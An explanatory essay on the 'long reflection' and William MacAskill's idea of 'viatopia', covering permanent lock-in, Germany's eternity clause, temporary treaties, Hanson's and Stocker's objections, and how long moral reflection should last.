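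*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early interviews in which William MacAskill describes the second phase. In one he imagines ten billion people, far better informed than we are, debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. In another he suggests a million years. He thinks even this is short relative to what is at stake, and likens it to thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation could last a billion years, spending 10,000 of them on reflection would be like spending 48 minutes choosing an 80,000-hour career, since each is 0.001% of the total.

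MacAskill wants people to keep as much as possible open during this period, including how they decide moral questions. They would promote only things that seem good on almost any view, such as knowledge, empathy and cooperation. He thinks it would be reckless to tell very capable AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. The systems could offer arguments, and perhaps create new experiences that bear on moral questions, while people kept the final judgment or handed it over very gradually. The debate might end in a compromise, with some parts of the universe devoted to art and ordinary human flourishing and others to pure bliss.

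Ord asks that people be confident about the broad shape of what they are aiming for before "each bold and potentially irreversible action". He doesn't ask them to stop all change in the meantime, so they could presumably go on electing governments and inventing new kinds of music. One of the main disputes between Ord and his critics is over how much people would have to give up.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a more general idea, *viatopia*, from words meaning "by way of this place". He used the term in 2025 and explains it in Forethought's January 2026 essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A viatopia is an intermediate stage from which a society can expect a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Lost hikers can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know which way is home, and MacAskill thinks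 a civilisation can likewise improve its position before it knows where it wants to go.

A footnote defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed *best feasible* outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those that a very intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

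Suppose a best feasible outcome is worth 100, and consider four societies:

| Society | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to end up worth 45 | 45 | No |
| 60% chance of 90, 40% chance of 5 | 56 | Yes |
| 70% chance of 90, 30% chance of −50 | 48 | No |
| 80% chance of 10, 20% chance of 0 | 8 | No |

The first society is perfectly secure but fails because it is certain to achieve less than half of what it could have. The second passes despite a 40% chance of turning out badly. The last uses figures that MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls close to his own views about us. He gives us at least an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a future worth less than 10% of the best if we do. By his standard, the present world is far from viatopia.

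The definition only works if we can say that one future is twice as good as another. For people who reject such comparisons, MacAskill suggests another definition, a state that very probably leads to a near-best outcome and is very unlikely to lead to an astronomically bad one. An outcome here means a society's whole history, so someone who thinks a benevolent dictator's seizure of power spoils everything that follows can count the seizure against the outcome.

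MacAskill's provisional list of features borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of *primary goods*, the things that rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and very low risks of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. Many futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win, and decisions should reflect what people want. The last item is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the others.

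This differs from utopianism, which describes an ideal society and then tries to build it. MacAskill thinks past utopias look dreadful to us and that ours would look dreadful to our descendants. He also rejects the opposite approach of fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which Popper called piecemeal engineering. Speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to have more time to prepare would each solve an urgent problem, and MacAskill argues that we need some idea of where society should be heading to choose between them. Most of the features on his list would also appeal to a piecemeal reformer, though, so the two approaches may conflict less often than he suggests.

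The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but MacAskill no longer wants to assume that the stage must last a long time. With enough help from machines, people might do the necessary thinking quickly. They might also learn by trying things out. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "meta-utopia" in which many communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on another. MacAskill hopes that the best societies would win out over time as people chose freely between them. For that to happen, people would have to be able to tell which society is better for them and afford to move there, and children and animals could do neither.

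### Fixing an outcome and fixing the means of revision

All these proposals depend on the difference between making an outcome permanent and making the ability to change outcomes permanent. A law that sets the tax rate at 30% forever fixes an outcome, while a law that guarantees an election every four years lets voters raise or lower taxes each time. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. He would lock in a process of deliberation that allows for experiments, but leave the results open.

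A society that protects this ability still has to forbid some choices. If a majority can abolish elections, one bad vote may take away voters' power to correct their mistakes. Mill made a similar point about individuals in *On Liberty*, arguing that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. Someone who does so gives up all later freedom, and protecting their freedom was the reason for respecting their choices.

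But a procedure can lock in an outcome without stating it. The unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation, for example, protected existing arrangements. A rule about who may vote can decide an issue before anyone has debated it. If digital minds get the vote, they might soon outnumber human voters many times over, and if they don't get it, humans will decide how to treat them. No neutral electorate exists to decide who should vote, so a society that claims to have fixed only its procedures may already have settled some of the most important questions.

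### Germany's eternity clause

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, allows amendments if two-thirds of each legislative chamber agree. But Article 79(3), known as the *eternity clause*, rules out some amendments, however large the majority, to protect the constitution's most basic principles.

The clause protects the division of the country into states, the states' participation in making federal law, and the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable and commits the state to human rights. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state, in which all public authority comes from the people and the law binds the government. The clause doesn't directly protect the articles between these two, though people sometimes think it does. For example, it protects freedom of expression, which is in Article 5, only as far as dignity or democracy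 requires.

The drafters had the Weimar Republic in mind. Its constitution let a two-thirds majority change almost anything, and in March 1933 the Reichstag used that power to pass the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was far from free, because the government had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the chamber. But the vote still gave the dictatorship an appearance of legality, which made it easier for officials and judges to go along with it.

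A sentence in a constitution probably wouldn't have stopped Hitler, but it could have denied him the appearance of legality and given officials a reason to refuse his orders. This might matter because dictators have usually depended on other people's obedience. It would matter much less if a ruler's soldiers and officials were loyal machines.

The clause has allowed a great deal of constitutional change. Germany has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times, and the Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment for violating the clause. In 1970 the court upheld an amendment that let the state tap telephones without telling the people affected and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. Three of the eight judges dissented. In 2004 the court upheld an amendment that allowed the police to bug private homes, but struck down much of the law implementing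 it, because human dignity protects the most intimate conversations. In 2009 it held that the clause limits how much power Germany may transfer to the European Union.

The clause doesn't list itself among the things it protects, so, as with the Corwin Amendment, lawmakers might try to repeal it first and then change what it protected. Most German lawyers think this would be invalid, because the clause would be pointless if lawmakers could get around it in two steps. Article 146, however, says that the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Whether the protected principles would still bind the people in that case is disputed, and the court left the question open in 2009.

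The Corwin Amendment used the same legal device as the eternity clause, but it would have protected slavery, which denied millions of people any say, whereas most of what the eternity clause protects helps people to have one. The clause also protects human dignity, which is more than a rule of procedure, since a society could vote regularly without respecting it. But the term is vague enough that each generation of judges has to decide what it requires, so its meaning can change even though its wording can't.

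### Candidates for a good lock-in

Lamerton offers three candidates for a positive lock-in, all of which would help prevent worse ones: preventing human extinction, never banning criticism, and preserving competition so that nobody gains a monopoly. Lamerton admits that this is somewhat paradoxical. A society that keeps improving will probably come to regret some of what it once thought worth making permanent, possibly including these candidates.

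The ban on banning criticism is the most attractive, because it lets people criticise every other mistake. They can also criticise the ban itself, and might persuade everyone that it should have an exception, such as for detailed instructions for making a plague. If the ban is permanent, they can't add the exception. If judges may decide that such instructions aren't criticism, the rule can adapt, but a government that controls the judges might have them decide that complaints about the government aren't criticism either.

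Preserving competition is a riskier choice. It can stop one group from dominating the rest, but it can also push everyone towards values that almost nobody would have chosen. Guaranteeing competition permanently would require some limit on what competitors may do to win, and people may not know in advance where to set that limit.

Preventing extinction keeps more options open than anything else, because extinction can't be reversed. A pessimist such as Knutsson might object that this commits humanity to existing even if existence is bad on the whole. Humanity could instead commit to preventing only extinction that nobody has chosen, which would let later generations decide whether to continue existing. But a society that may choose to die out needs a rule about how many people have to agree, and the outvoted minority would have a lot to lose.

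The paradox is less troubling if permanence comes in degrees. If changing a rule takes a two-thirds majority in two parliaments ten years apart, the rule is hard to change in a panic, but a generation that has really changed its mind can still change it. Whoever writes such a rule only has to judge correctly how long a mistaken enthusiasm is likely to last, whereas a rule that can never be changed has to suit every future situation.

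### Agreements with an end date

People could make most new arrangements temporary instead of choosing what to make permanent. MacAskill proposes *explicitly temporary commitments*, under which any major new law or institution would lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorised it. This resembles Jefferson's rule, but MacAskill has a newer reason, that machines might soon be able to enforce an agreement indefinitely. He adds that the period needn't be in calendar time. If machines do most of the thinking, 20 years might bring centuries' worth of change, so a law could instead expire after computers have done a certain amount of work.

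His example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries set it up in 1964 under "interim agreements". They began negotiating "definitive" ones five years later, and these came into force four years after that. The United States dominated satellite technology at the start, and other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

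Space resources are a natural subject for this kind of agreement. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Almost everything else that people could ever use lies outside the solar system. MacAskill expects whoever arrives first to keep what they take, and says he doesn't know what a fair division would be.

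A temporary treaty would let countries agree on something before they can answer that question. MacAskill mentions a rule that no single country or company may harness most of the sun's output, or claim most of the star systems within reach, this century. The treaty could also take effect only after some trigger, such as the space economy growing to 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments that think large-scale space settlement is centuries away would give up almost nothing by signing. Ord suggests adding a clause to new space laws that makes travel beyond the solar system depend on international agreement.

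A temporary agreement keeps options open only if people can undo what happens before it expires. If an agreement banned claiming star systems for 20 years, nearly all of them would still be there to divide when it ended. If it instead allowed claims for 20 years, the settlers would remain after it expired, along with their machines and perhaps their weapons, and the question of how to divide the systems would no longer be open.

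A temporary treaty could also become permanent because countries are afraid to let it lapse. If the alternative to renewal is a race to seize the solar system, they may keep renewing terms that most of them dislike. With a 95% chance of renewal every 20 years, the treaty would last about 400 years on average, and with a 99% chance, about 2,000. This may be fine for a treaty that prevents a war, but an expiry date doesn't guarantee that people will reconsider the terms.

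The renewed terms may also favour whoever gained most from the previous ones. Suppose two countries with equally large economies sign a treaty, and under it one economy grows by 10% a year and the other by 5%. When the treaty comes up for renewal after 20 years, the first economy is about two and a half times as large as the second, and its government can demand better terms or threaten to walk away. MacAskill warns that countries might spend enormous resources competing for influence before each renewal. Shorter treaties would leave less time for one side to pull ahead, but would bring more of these contests. It might work better for the treaty to specify in advance what happens if talks fail, and to make that outcome one that neither side wants.

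Temporary commitments don't suit every part of a viatopia. If the rules that guarantee free debate expire every 20 years, someone who wants to end free debate only has to block one renewal. Temporary commitments work best for issues that people know too little about to settle well, such as the ownership of space or the rights of AI systems, and worst for the rules that let people revise earlier decisions.

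### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, thinks the long reflection would need a government powerful enough to lock in values itself. He argues that irreversible change usually comes from many small local choices that influence each other, rather than from one momentous decision. Within a few decades, these choices add up to a transformation that would be extremely hard to reverse. Nobody voted to rebuild cities around the car, for example, and by the time people could judge the result, it was very expensive to undo. Stopping changes like this for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic.

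Hanson adds that the control would change people. Those who grew up in a world of endless discussion would get used to it, and many would come to see it as the proper way to live. If ending the stage required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it by refusing to agree, perhaps forever.

Ord's partial answer is that humanity could reach existential security with the "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone. He also wants people to be careful only about bold steps that could settle much of the future. Hanson allows that we might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. So they disagree largely about how many changes would have to wait. A ban on settling other stars would be fairly easy to define, and a large launch is hard to hide. Stopping millions of parents from making small genetic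 improvements to their children would be much harder, although over a few generations these could change human nature more than a distant colony would.

If only the easy cases have to wait, the stage needs much less power than Hanson supposes, but much of the future will become fixed while people are still debating. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to accept something closer to Hanson's world government.

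The danger of a veto depends on the rule for ending the stage. Suppose ten blocs of countries each have an independent 80% chance of being ready to move on. If all ten must agree, the chance of ending the stage is only about 11%. If six are enough, it is about 97%, but then four blocs may have to accept an irreversible step they consider a terrible mistake. A sensible rule might require near-unanimity for steps that affect everyone and much less agreement for steps that a few blocs could take alone.

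MacAskill shares some of Hanson's worry about central power. In the interview with Wiblin, he says that any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, and that people with total power are less likely to reflect on them because nobody pushes back. If a single powerful project has to build superintelligent AI, he would prefer that a coalition of democracies run it rather than one country. With five countries, each with a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five become authoritarian is about 1 in 3,000 if the risks are independent. They probably aren't, since the same technology could tempt all five governments at once. Wiblin objects that a coalition that has to suppress its competitors to stay ahead looks like the start of a power grab, and MacAskill agrees that there is "a huge tension".

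### Can safety come first?

The long reflection puts safety before debate, but the steps that make people safe may be among those they were supposed to debate. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* gives the example of nuclear war. Eliminating the risk might require a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either would shape everything that followed. MacAskill imagines that people might also enhance their own intelligence before the debate, although they would want to debate whether to alter human nature. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry concludes that there may be no separate stages, because at every point people have to trade some safety against some freedom to choose later.

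This is a strong objection to a strict sequence but a weaker one to a viatopia, which has no fixed order. Temporary commitments can also reduce the damage. For example, countries might accept inspections of their laboratories for 20 years without agreeing to them forever. But some steps can't be temporary, such as enhancing a generation's intelligence, because nobody could then ask the original people what they thought of it.

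Stocker also doubts that the peace would hold. Whoever broke it first might get the best of the galaxy, so everyone would have a reason to launch early, and he argues that once this was widely known, nobody would expect the reflection to finish. That goes too far, because countries that could see a launch coming might be able to stop or punish it. Even so, a long reflection gives people many chances to break the peace. If the chance that someone breaks it is only 1% per century, a reflection meant to last 100 centuries will probably never finish.

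The earlier objection that option value helps least in the worst futures applies here too. Lukas Gloor, whose essay MichaelA quotes, thinks most future suffering would come from things going wrong by accident, with compassionate people no longer in control, so no long reflection would take place. He still sees some value in leaving questions to later generations, since they will know more and might discover dangers we have missed.

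### Who debates, and would they agree?

One reader of Forethought's essay objects to the word "we", arguing that if humanity could hold a productive discussion about where it wants to go, it would have done so already. Most people might not take part, and somebody would have to decide which questions came first and who counted as an expert. That person could influence the answers through the order of the questions, without banning anything.

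The participants would also bring their society's blind spots. As Stocker points out, Aristotle defended slavery while living in a city that depended on it. If people reached the safe stage by creating and deleting trillions of conscious machines, they would have a strong motive to conclude that the machines hadn't mattered. *The Long (Self-)Correction* is even more pessimistic. It lists among humanity's flaws that we are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad. Correcting such flaws would take a long time and might never succeed.

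Even good participants might not agree. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some genuine values conflict and can't be combined. No amount of discussion, for example, would produce a city with both the personal freedom of Athens and the discipline of Sparta. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, reports further doubts from MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse. Much of today's agreement is about things that are useful for many purposes, such as health and wealth. Two people may both want to help others, one for their own happiness and the other out of duty, but they could disagree once technology lets people be happy without helping anyone. People who start from different moral views may also disagree about what counts as good reflection, so more reflection could drive them further apart.

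If very well-informed people still disagreed after thousands of years, MacAskill would begin to doubt that there was a correct answer. They could then bargain. Suppose one group strongly wants nobody anywhere to keep animals in pain, and another slightly prefers to continue the practice. If ending it is worth 10 to the first group and is a loss of 1 to the second, the first can offer the second something it values at 5, and both will be better off. But bargaining also rewards threats. A third group could announce that it will start torturing animals unless somebody pays it not to. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this a major problem, and a viatopia would need rules against such threats before the bargaining began.

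So reflection could be useful even if people never came to agree, as long as they learned which disagreements were permanent and how to live with them.

### How long should it last?

Stocker objects that the people who live through the reflection would make sacrifices for a future they will never see. A stage of 10,000 years would span about 500 generations. He quotes the Russian writer Alexander Herzen, who refused to treat living people as pillars holding up a floor for others to dance on. That image would suit a society of forced labour better than the one MacAskill describes, which has already ended poverty. Its members would mostly give up things like settling the stars, but some would lose more. If the rules delayed a treatment for ageing because longer lives might entrench the powerful, people would die waiting for it, and they would take little comfort in the reflection being short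 compared with a billion years.

Whether a long wait is worthwhile for the future overall depends on how fast people learn and how safe they are. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the right values would make the future worth 100 and the wrong ones 10, and that people are now 60% likely to choose correctly. Further thought can raise that chance to at most 95%, and each century closes half the remaining gap. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is either 1% or 0.01% per century.

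| Centuries of reflection | Expected value at 1% risk | Expected value at 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 88.8 | 91.5 |
| 5 | 89.9 | 94.5 |
| 10 | 86.3 | 95.4 |
| 100 | 35.0 | 94.5 |

At the higher risk, the best time to stop is after about five centuries, and a 10,000-year reflection is much worse than none. At the lower risk, the best time is after about eleven centuries, but continuing for 10,000 years lowers the result by less than one point. This supports Ord's decision to put safety first, since a safe civilisation loses little if it misjudges when to stop. It also suggests that very long reflections make sense only if moral learning is slow. If each halving took ten centuries instead of one, the case for reflecting for thousands of years would be much stronger.

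Stocker considers whether the reflection could be over in days. By one estimate, everyone who has ever lived has done about 10³⁶ mental operations, and a computer the size of a planet could do 10⁴² every second, matching all human thought so far in a millionth of a second. A short reflection would leave little time for anyone to break the peace or for a central power to entrench itself. But Stocker points out that people would still have to survive until they had built the computer, and he doubts that more computation is what moral philosophy lacks. Thucydides could write his history, which he meant to last for all time, only because he had lived through a particular war. If people learn about values partly by living in different ways, that part of the reflection can't go much faster than their lives do.

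Stocker suspects that the long reflection might never end, because a civilisation able to spend 10,000 years on philosophy might see no reason to do anything else. A reader of Forethought's essay welcomes that prospect and proposes "viatopia all the way down", in which every answer stays provisional and society is always on the way to something better. The reader fears that society might otherwise abandon viatopia for a grand vision that later proves narrow.

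People who debate forever and put off every large decision have in effect chosen the society they live in. If life there is worth less than half of what was possible, that society was never a viatopia by MacAskill's definition, because it was never on track for anything better. People who instead act on their best current answer, see how it goes and keep the power to change it do make progress, even if they never declare that they have finished. They would still have to decide what to do about irreversible steps, such as sending settlers beyond the reach of any later government. They could refuse all such steps and give up whatever those steps would have made possible, or take some and accept that those decisions are final.
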